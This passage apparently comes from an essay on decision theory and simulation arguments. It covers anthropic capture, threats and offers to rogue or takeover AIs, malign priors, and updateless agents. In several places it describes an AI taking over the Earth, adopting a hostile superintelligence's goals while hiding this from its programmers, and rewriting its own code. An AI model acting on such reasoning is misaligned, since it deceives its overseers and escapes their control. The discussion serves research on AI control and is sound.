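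Müller's calculation for Boltzmann brains, which form by chance from random fluctuations, doesn't settle this question. A large enough universe might contain 10^90 of these brains in exactly your state. But a short program that picks out random fluctuations would almost never produce x, and a program that searched for x would have to contain all of x. Simulators copy x on purpose, so a short program can read x from their universe without containing it. *Algorithmic idealism* acknowledges that its conclusion about simulations still needs a rigorous proof.

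In *Realism about the external world* (2026), McQueen and Müller debate a related weakness. McQueen objects that an observer's state includes more than the observer is aware of, so it may contain traces of the observer's real surroundings. Müller accepts that this can happen. Someone who is about to learn that their whole life was a simulation might carry unconscious information that makes the discovery likely, and relying on conscious memories alone would badly mislead them.

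### The lengths that would decide the matter

For a measure that charges for location, as UDASSA does, the simulators' lead over the original is roughly

lead in bits = (U_T + P_T) − (U_S + P_S + R) + log₂ N.

U_T and U_S are the bits needed to specify the target universe and the simulating universe. P_T is the length of the pointer to the real decision-maker, and P_S is the length of the pointer to one copy, including the bits that select this decision-maker from all those the simulators copy. R is the penalty for civilisations that could run such simulations but don't, and N is the number of copies with pointers of about length P_S. A positive lead means the copies outweigh the original.

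Some measures leave out terms. An agent that weights whole universes by simplicity and treats everything inside them alike only needs to compare U_T with U_S, then consider the stakes in each. Kosoy and Appel's agent also ignores the pointers and the number of copies.

The available guesses don't settle whether the lead is positive or negative. Xu's range for the length of the simulators' program is 10 to 1,000 bytes, so U_S and its read-out rule together take 80 to 8,000 bits. R is 10 bits using Christiano's figure for reluctant civilisations and 20 bits using Cohen's.

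P_T is even less certain. One of Steiner's readers estimated that the observable universe contains about 10^185 of the smallest volumes physicists consider meaningful and has lasted about 10^62 of the smallest time intervals. About 820 bits would then be enough to specify any place and moment. Steiner answered that in a quantum universe the pointer must also pick out a branch of history, and that a few years of listening to a Geiger counter could add 10^8 bits. If the simulators copy decision-makers from all those branches, P_S includes the same extra bits and they cancel. If the simulators can single out their target without those bits, this term is far larger than all the others.

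Nobody can calculate such lengths in general, because no program can find the shortest description of every string. A program that computes a universe gives an upper limit on that universe's description length, but a shorter program might exist. Comparing two upper limits therefore doesn't show which true length is smaller.

We lack even good upper limits, because physicists don't have a complete set of laws for our universe, and nobody has written down a very simple universe and shown that intelligent life evolves there. R depends on the motives of civilisations that nobody has observed. All the lengths also depend on the choice of universal machine, and a different machine could shift the result by more than Cohen's 51 bits against the simulators or Kosoy's hundred bits in their favour.

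## Should an updateless agent give in to simulators?

Even if simulated copies of an agent carry far more weight than the original, the agent may have good reasons to refuse what the simulators want. It has to consider how much depends on its choice in each place where it runs, and whether the simulators would have copied it if they had expected it to refuse. The first well-known example of such pressure had a human target.

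### From Dr. Evil to distant superintelligences

*Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (Elga, 2004) describes a villain, Dr. Evil, who is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable base on the Moon. His enemies write to him that they have made a duplicate of him in a replica of the base, and that the duplicate is reading the same message. They will treat the duplicate well if he surrenders within ten minutes and torture him otherwise. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should consider himself equally likely to be the duplicate or the original, and should therefore surrender.

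Dr. Evil might object that he remembers being Dr. Evil. Elga answers with a case in which researchers duplicate a sleeping man, Al, and toss a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads. They wake only Al if it lands heads and only the duplicate if it lands tails. Whoever wakes should still give heads a 10% chance, because he knew that somebody with these memories would wake either way. If he trusted his memory of being Al, he would have to be certain that the coin had landed heads.

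Elga was uneasy about the conclusion because it meant the fate of the Earth might depend on a race to create brains in vats. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his base with hundreds of them, each in the same state of mind as his own and each facing torture if it surrendered. His enemies could answer with thousands, and he could answer with millions.

In 2007 Rolf Nelson proposed using the same trick on a rogue AI that wants only to finish a long calculation and would destroy humanity to get the computing power. People could promise now that, if they build a friendly superintelligence instead, they will have it simulate the rogue AI up to the moment when the rogue AI decides whether to attack. They would switch the simulated copy off if it attacked, and let it finish its calculation harmlessly if it didn't. A real rogue AI that had read the promise couldn't be sure that it wasn't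 the copy.

Nelson's *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012) lists many ways the plan could fail. The AI might ignore all coercion as a matter of policy, or retaliate against it. Other simulators might want something else and have far more influence. The AI might also lose more by holding back than humanity could spare for it. Nelson noted that people never change what they do when they hear simulation arguments, and that powerful AIs might be the same.

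Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* lists "anthropic capture" among ways of controlling an AI. The AI thinks it may be in a simulation, so it tries to behave in ways that the simulators would reward.

Christiano and Yudkowsky worried about the reverse case, in which strangers capture an AI that is supposed to serve us. Yudkowsky expects this to happen by default if the AI reasons about what causes its observations, believes that distant superintelligences care about our part of the universe, and has goals that depend on its beliefs about its surroundings. The harm comes entirely from the AI's own model of the superintelligences, since no signal from them ever reaches it. They would prefer the AI to believe they are running simulations of it without having to run any. But if the AI could tell whether the simulations existed, they would have reason to run them, since copying a young AI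 takes very few resources compared with what they would gain by controlling its future.

Christiano thought that an AI convinced it was in a simulation should learn from its mistakes. If it predicted a hundred times that the simulators would intervene, and they never did, it should stop expecting them to. Yudkowsky doubted that this belief was a mistake if the simulators really were running millions of copies.

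Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* recommends designing the first advanced AIs not to think about alien civilisations at all, partly because of the risk of blackmail. An AI that imagines a hostile superintelligence in enough detail might conclude that the superintelligence will do something terrible unless the AI adopts its goals and hides the change from the programmers. But an AI might naturally think about aliens when wondering why we have never seen any. Christiano considered it futile to try to keep a sophisticated AI from having thoughts that people have already had.

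### Counting copies or weighing stakes

Matolcsi's *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* describes an AI that only makes predictions. When asked whether humanity should fight its alien neighbours, the AI concludes that it is probably one of many simulated copies that take little compute to run, so it predicts whatever the simulators would show a copy.

A farmer whose planet is about to come under new control has no more reason than Kosoy's milkmaid to think he is in such a simulation, but the AI has concluded that he doesn't exist. Programming the AI to treat people as real wouldn't solve the problem, because simulating everyone on Earth would still take few resources compared with what could be gained by influencing a whole universe.

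Matolcsi thinks the bigger mistake was to ask for a probability. Suppose each of a million copies controls one unit of resources, and the original controls 10^12 units. The original's decision then matters a million times as much as all the copies' decisions combined, even though almost every instance of the agent is a copy. If the original would lose 1% of its resources, or 10^10 units, by giving in, the simulators couldn't make up for this by doubling every copy's resources. The copies would gain only 10^6 units in total, a ten-thousandth of the loss.

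Matolcsi applies this to everyday choices. While writing about simulations, he thought there was a decent chance he was in a small one that would soon end, perhaps with a message of thanks across the sky. But he wouldn't have accepted a $100 bet on seeing the message, because money is worthless to him if his world is about to end. He bets as if he lived in the unsimulated world, where his decisions matter most.

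An updateless agent automatically gives more weight to places where more is at stake, since the sum it maximises already includes the stakes. A pure predictor can't do the same because its task doesn't make accuracy more important in one place than in another.

Copies matter more to an agent when each copy can fully get what the agent wants. If an agent cares only about surviving, and counts each instance's survival equally, the survival of a million copies matters a million times as much to it as the survival of the original. Nelson's rogue AI is also easier to influence than one that wants as many resources as possible, because the calculation it wants to carry out can be done just as well in a simulation as in the real world.

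The argument from stakes also assumes that the agent already knows what it values. If an AI is still learning its goals by watching people, simulators could show its copies creatures that look human but want something else. An AI that concluded these creatures were the people it was supposed to serve would weigh the stakes by the wrong values. Yudkowsky's AI, which serves whoever causes its keystrokes, has the same weakness.

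### Rewards outside the simulation

Simulators can give the agent more reason to comply by offering resources in their own universe. Suppose they give each copy that complies 10^7 units outside the simulation. A million copies would then receive 10^13 units, ten times what the original controls. If the simulators' universe has the same weight as the original's, an agent that values resources equally in both should comply, even if the original loses everything it controls.

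Most requests would be for much less than that. If the simulators want only a millionth of the original's resources, or 10^6 units, anything more than one unit per copy is enough. An updateless agent would respond the same way if a single copy received the whole reward.

Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* relies on rewards from outside the simulation. Humans who had built a friendly superintelligence, like the survivors Soares discusses, would simulate AIs that have just taken over the Earth. They would give ten real planets to any of these AIs that left the Earth to its people.

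Suppose humanity makes one such payment in each universe where it succeeds. An updateless AI that expects people to keep the promise should accept if those universes weigh more than a tenth as much as the ones where it has really taken over. An AI that updates must change its own code before it learns too much, and Matolcsi makes this a condition of payment. Otherwise it could spare the Earth until it was sure it wasn't in a simulation and then take it. An updateless AI would keep the bargain without changing its code.

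Matolcsi mentions large outside rewards only in a footnote to the argument about stakes, and doubts that they affect the argument much. A universe with enough resources to provide them may also contain unsimulated agents who face similar decisions with even more at stake. If 10^20 units depended on one such agent's choice, and that agent followed the same policy, complying could lose more there than the 10^13 units the simulators had offered. Outside rewards therefore reverse the argument only if complying loses little in those agents' situations or if the policy doesn't apply to them.

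### Refusing so that nobody asks

Simulators who want to influence an agent have no reason to copy it if it will ignore them. In a discussion of Nelson's proposal, a reader gave payoffs for an agent with an even chance of being real or simulated. If the agent is real, it loses 10 by complying and gains 50 by refusing. If it is simulated, it gains 10 by complying and loses 100 by refusing. Complying therefore averages 0 and refusing averages −25, so the agent should comply.

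This calculation assumes the copy exists whatever she does. Suppose instead that the simulators can predict her policy and will make a copy only if she would comply. A policy of complying then gives the original −10 and the copy 10, for a total of 0, while refusing gives the original 50 and leaves no copy to punish. An updateless agent that gives both universes equal weight should therefore refuse. Dr. Evil could protect himself in the same way, since his enemies would gain nothing from a duplicate if they knew he would never surrender.

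An updating agent has more difficulty with this reasoning. Once it is convinced that the copies exist, it treats their existence as settled and considers only what would happen to it if it refused. An updateless agent evaluates its policy from a point of view where the simulators have not yet decided whether to create the copies.

The refusal has to be very reliable to deter simulators. If running the copies uses one unit of resources and the simulators gain a thousand when the original gives in, they should go ahead whenever they see more than a 0.1% chance that it will. They may also be unable to tell a firm agent from a weak one. If one agent in a hundred gives in, it may be worth copying all hundred, and the simulators will then punish the copies of the other ninety-nine for refusing.

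A reader made a version of the refusal argument in the discussion of *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. The reply was that an agent needs a model of its situation before it can reason about such a game, and that the model comes from its prior. If simulators have captured the prior, the model may not include simulators and might just start to predict that most available actions lead to disaster. The agent can't distrust its beliefs on the grounds that they have been manipulated against it, because that would be another belief.

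This reply is strongest against agents whose models are black boxes. Dai's updateless agent considers whole programs, so it could in principle notice that the simulators in one program act only on a prediction of its own policy. But it needs a way to work out what would be true if its own code gave a different answer. The reader who defended refusal admitted that nobody has formalised this step, which Dai's original theory leaves to the "mathematical intuition" module.

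The simulators might also have committed themselves first. A rogue AI could rewrite itself to ignore threats before it looked at the outside world, and simulators who saw this would have no reason to threaten it. But if they had already resolved to punish every AI that did so, the AI might do better to leave its code alone. One commenter wrote the choice as an inequality. The AI should make itself deaf to threats if

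P_b × P_n > P_g,

where P_b is its chance of success if it takes over, P_g is its chance if it behaves well, and P_n is the probability that nobody is simulating it. If P_b is 99% and P_g is 90%, it should ignore threats when P_n is above about 91%. The inequality treats P_n as fixed. If the simulators leave deaf AIs alone, P_n rises to 1 for any AI that makes itself deaf, and ignoring threats is always better.

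Each side therefore wants to fix its policy first and have the other reason about that policy and adapt to it. This resembles Elga's race, with early commitments in place of brains in vats. Updateless decision theory doesn't determine which side wins when both are updateless.

### Threats and offers

Refusing everything would also mean turning down the ten planets, which are an offer rather than a threat. An offer leaves the agent better off, by its own values, than if the simulators had never existed, and a threat leaves it worse off. Suppose the two universes have equal weight, the agent loses 10 units of value at home by complying, and the simulators can add or destroy 100 units of something it values.

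| What the simulators do | Result of complying | Result of refusing | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay 100 to an agent that complies | 90 | 0 | Comply |
| Destroy 100 whenever an agent refuses | −10 | −100 | Comply |
| Threaten only agents they expect to give in | −10 | 0 | Refuse |

The refusal argument works only in the last case. If the agent isn't sure which kind of threat it faces, it should refuse as long as the chance of unconditional punishment is below 10%. Simulators have some reason not to punish unconditionally, since destroying things takes effort and won't change the mind of an agent that has already refused. But they may do it to make other agents take them seriously.

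By this test, Nelson's plan is closer to an offer than to the deterrent he called it. A rogue AI that wants the calculation done somewhere loses nothing when somebody creates a copy that might also complete it. The plan feels like a threat to an updating AI because it means the AI might be the copy, and someone might switch it off. Matolcsi deliberately avoids threats, so a simulated AI that harms people would get no planets but could still retire to a computer of its own.

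Threats have one advantage over offers when the target learns from experience. Wyeth pointed out that an agent soon notices when a promised reward doesn't arrive, but an agent that always obeys never finds out whether the threatened punishment was real. Another commenter answered that broken promises can be just as effective if the simulators ask for something irreversible, such as handing over all power, before the reward is due. An updateless agent would respond differently after either kind of experience only if its policy already called for that.

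Even a generous offer has no effect if an equally likely simulator offers the same amount for the opposite behaviour. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI has no particular reason to expect simulators who want it to spare humanity. Some alien might be just as upset if the AI let people live. The AI would have to weigh such remote possibilities against the resources people control, which would definitely be useful to it.

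Matolcsi thinks the possibilities don't balance. The most obvious people to simulate an AI takeover on Earth are the descendants of humans who avoided one, and they would want the AI to treat people well. He published his proposal partly so that a future AI would find evidence that some people intend to reward it. If the offers for and against sparing humanity differ even slightly, the agent should act on the difference. Suppose simulators who want people to live have 3% as much weight as the agent's home universe, and those who want the opposite have 2%. If both offer the same reward, the net weight is 1%, so sparing humanity is worthwhile only if the reward is more than a hundred times what the agent gives up.

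*Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom 2014) suggests deliberately building an AI that accepts such offers, in case we can't give it good goals directly. The AI would want every region of space the size of our observable universe to contain a "cookie", such as a particular one-megabyte file. Distant AIs could make these using very few resources and so gain influence over ours, and some of them might use that influence to help people. The design would have to count only AIs that arose independently. Otherwise a distant AI could gain influence by creating many copies of itself, much as Dr. Evil's enemies could by making more duplicates. Bostrom also notes that an AI that wants only paperclips might discount simulations and other far-fetched possibilities, and so have no interest in trading. This would protect it from threats of this kind, but people trying to save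 us couldn't trade with it either.

### Obeying imaginary lizards

An updateless agent can also end up obeying beings who never simulate it. Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes an agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) and initially gives a 50% chance to finding itself in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards intrinsically value the behaviour of agents who update, so they give a large reward to anyone whose policy is to act like such an agent. This includes refusing Omega's request for $100 in the counterfactual mugging.

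Although the agent finds itself on Earth, where there are no lizards, it still gives Lizard World its original weight, so it refuses to pay Omega if the lizards' reward for refusing is large enough. In Dai's version of the mugging, a policy of paying gains $4,950 more on average than a policy of refusing. If Lizard World had a thousandth of Earth's weight, the agent would refuse for any reward above $4.95 million.

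Demski argues that people who say updateless agents pay Omega are assuming that nothing else in the prior interferes. But agents need broad priors to learn, and a broad prior such as the universal prior gives some weight to many strange worlds. An updateless agent with such a prior might obey imaginary lizards forever, no matter how much it learned about Earth.

Dai replied that updating agents can have the same problem. Such an agent might start with a high probability that a god who never otherwise intervenes will reward it after death for not eating apples. It would then avoid apples all its life, since nothing it saw could refute the idea. Dai thought that reasonable priors would give such gods little weight, and that working out what makes a prior reasonable is a philosophical problem.

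Demski agreed that the apple god is a problem, but thought updateless agents were much worse off because they also have to deal with the lizards. The apple god belongs to the agent's own world, so evidence can't rule it out. The lizards influence the agent even though it can see that it isn't in their world. A good prior would help in both cases, but an updateless agent needs a better one.

Another reader pointed out that the lizards matter only if they outweigh the anti-lizards, who reward the opposite behaviour. Demski conceded that the original claim was too strong, but he still didn't expect everything to cancel out. He thought an updateless agent would often care more about other possible worlds than about what it knew of its own world, if nobody had designed its prior with this problem in mind.

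### Updateless, but open to a better prior

"Open-minded updatelessness" is an attempt to keep the advantages of commitment without committing to a bad prior. In its original form, the agent revises its prior when it becomes aware of possibilities it had overlooked, or when it changes its mind about how to choose a prior. It then picks the policy that is best according to the revised prior, and is otherwise updateless.

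Demski explains the appeal of this by imagining that we know exactly what people value and have to give an updateless AI a prior. We would want it to use our own prior, but we can't describe that precisely. Suppose we had narrowed it down to two candidates, and following one would be catastrophic by the standards of the other. We would want the AI to find out which was right and drop the other, rather than compromise between them forever. We are in the same position ourselves, since we are still working out which prior we endorse.

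One critic thought an ordinary updateless agent could already learn what people value. Suppose an AI thinks people are equally likely to value rainbows or puppies, and will later find out which. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. A policy of finding out and then making whichever one people value averages 95, while always making rainbows averages only 50, so the updateless AI chooses the policy that learns.

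Demski replied that this changes if each set of values also covers what happens in the universe where the other set is correct. Always making rainbows then scores 100 in each universe under the rainbow values, for a total of 200. At half the weight, this is worth 100, compared with 95 for making the right thing in each universe. The updateless AI therefore makes rainbows even after it has learned that the people around it want puppies.

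Demski considers a condition called Eventual Learning, which would force an agent to accept the facts in the end. At time t, the agent chooses its policy using the beliefs it held at some earlier time f(t), which may lag far behind t but must keep growing without limit. Suppose Omega returns every week, forever, and asks for another $100 over the same coin toss. An ordinary updateless agent always pays. An agent whose policy lagged a year behind its evidence would pay about 52 times and then stop. If the coin had landed the other way, the lagging agent would have collected about $520,000.

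This agent would still pay if Omega tossed a new coin each week, because its policy would never yet reflect the latest toss. It would stop obeying the lizards after about a year on Earth. But it would be a less trustworthy partner, since it might break a bargain once its beliefs caught up. It might also refuse less firmly, because once it had updated on the existence of simulators who punish refusal, it would no longer count the benefit of not attracting them in the first place.

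Demski doesn't insist that every rational agent satisfy this condition, and also considers a compromise based on bargaining, which treats the two outcomes of the coin toss as parties that must agree on a policy. The agent maximises the product of what the two parties end up with. Suppose the agent has $500 and Omega will ask five times.

| Times the agent pays | Money if the coin landed well | Money if it landed badly | Product |
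|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice, whereas an agent that maximised the average would pay all five times. Similar reasoning might let an agent ignore worlds such as the lizards', whose inhabitants ask a great deal of every other world. Demski admits the idea is rough. The unlucky side gets nothing for its payments, so it has no reason to join the bargain unless the bargain is part of a larger one.

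An agent that departs from pure updatelessness gives up something by the standards of its original prior, so it might want to rewrite itself to prevent this. Demski answers that nobody has proved an updateless agent would leave its own code alone either, and that one with a crude prior might change its code out of ignorance. Another critic thought no general solution was possible, because somebody might punish any particular update and an agent can't tell in advance which updates are safe. Demski would settle for an agent that behaves updatelessly some of the time and learns the rest of the time.

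### How early should the agent commit?

Wyeth's 2025 essay *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* objects most strongly to fixing a policy by the agent's earliest beliefs about mathematics. An agent can't work out all the consequences of what it knows at once, so it starts out uncertain about logical facts as well as physical ones. Dai's theory treats both kinds alike. Wyeth wouldn't build a robot this way, because an early mistake about mathematics could make it follow a stupid strategy forever.

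A commenter on Demski's essay suggested that an agent be updateless about physics but learn about logic in the ordinary way. Such an agent would still pay when Omega tosses a coin. It would eventually stop paying if Omega used a digit of pi instead, because it would come to treat the digit's value as settled.

Wyeth prefers an agent that uses everything it now knows to decide which commitments to make from now on, and judges each policy by what adopting it is evidence for. This agent would pay Omega if, before the coin landed, it had expected to meet predictors of that kind. It would have no reason to care about lizards if it already knew that it lived on Earth and believed that only one universe was real.

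Starting late gives less protection against simulators who copy the agent exactly. An agent that sees no lizards can rule out being in Lizard World, but it can't rule out being a copy by looking around, because the copies see the same things. If it commits before it worries about simulations, it can still resolve to ignore threats and weigh offers by their stakes, but if it waits until it is convinced the copies exist, it may have lost its best reason for refusing.

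Wyeth admits that this agent could also commit too early. If it can rewrite itself freely, it might start doing so as soon as it is created, when it knows almost nothing, and its later changes might be hard to understand. It would at least use whatever mathematics it had worked out by the time of each change. Wyeth thinks nobody should give a new agent the means to modify itself unless they can safely undo the changes and restart it.
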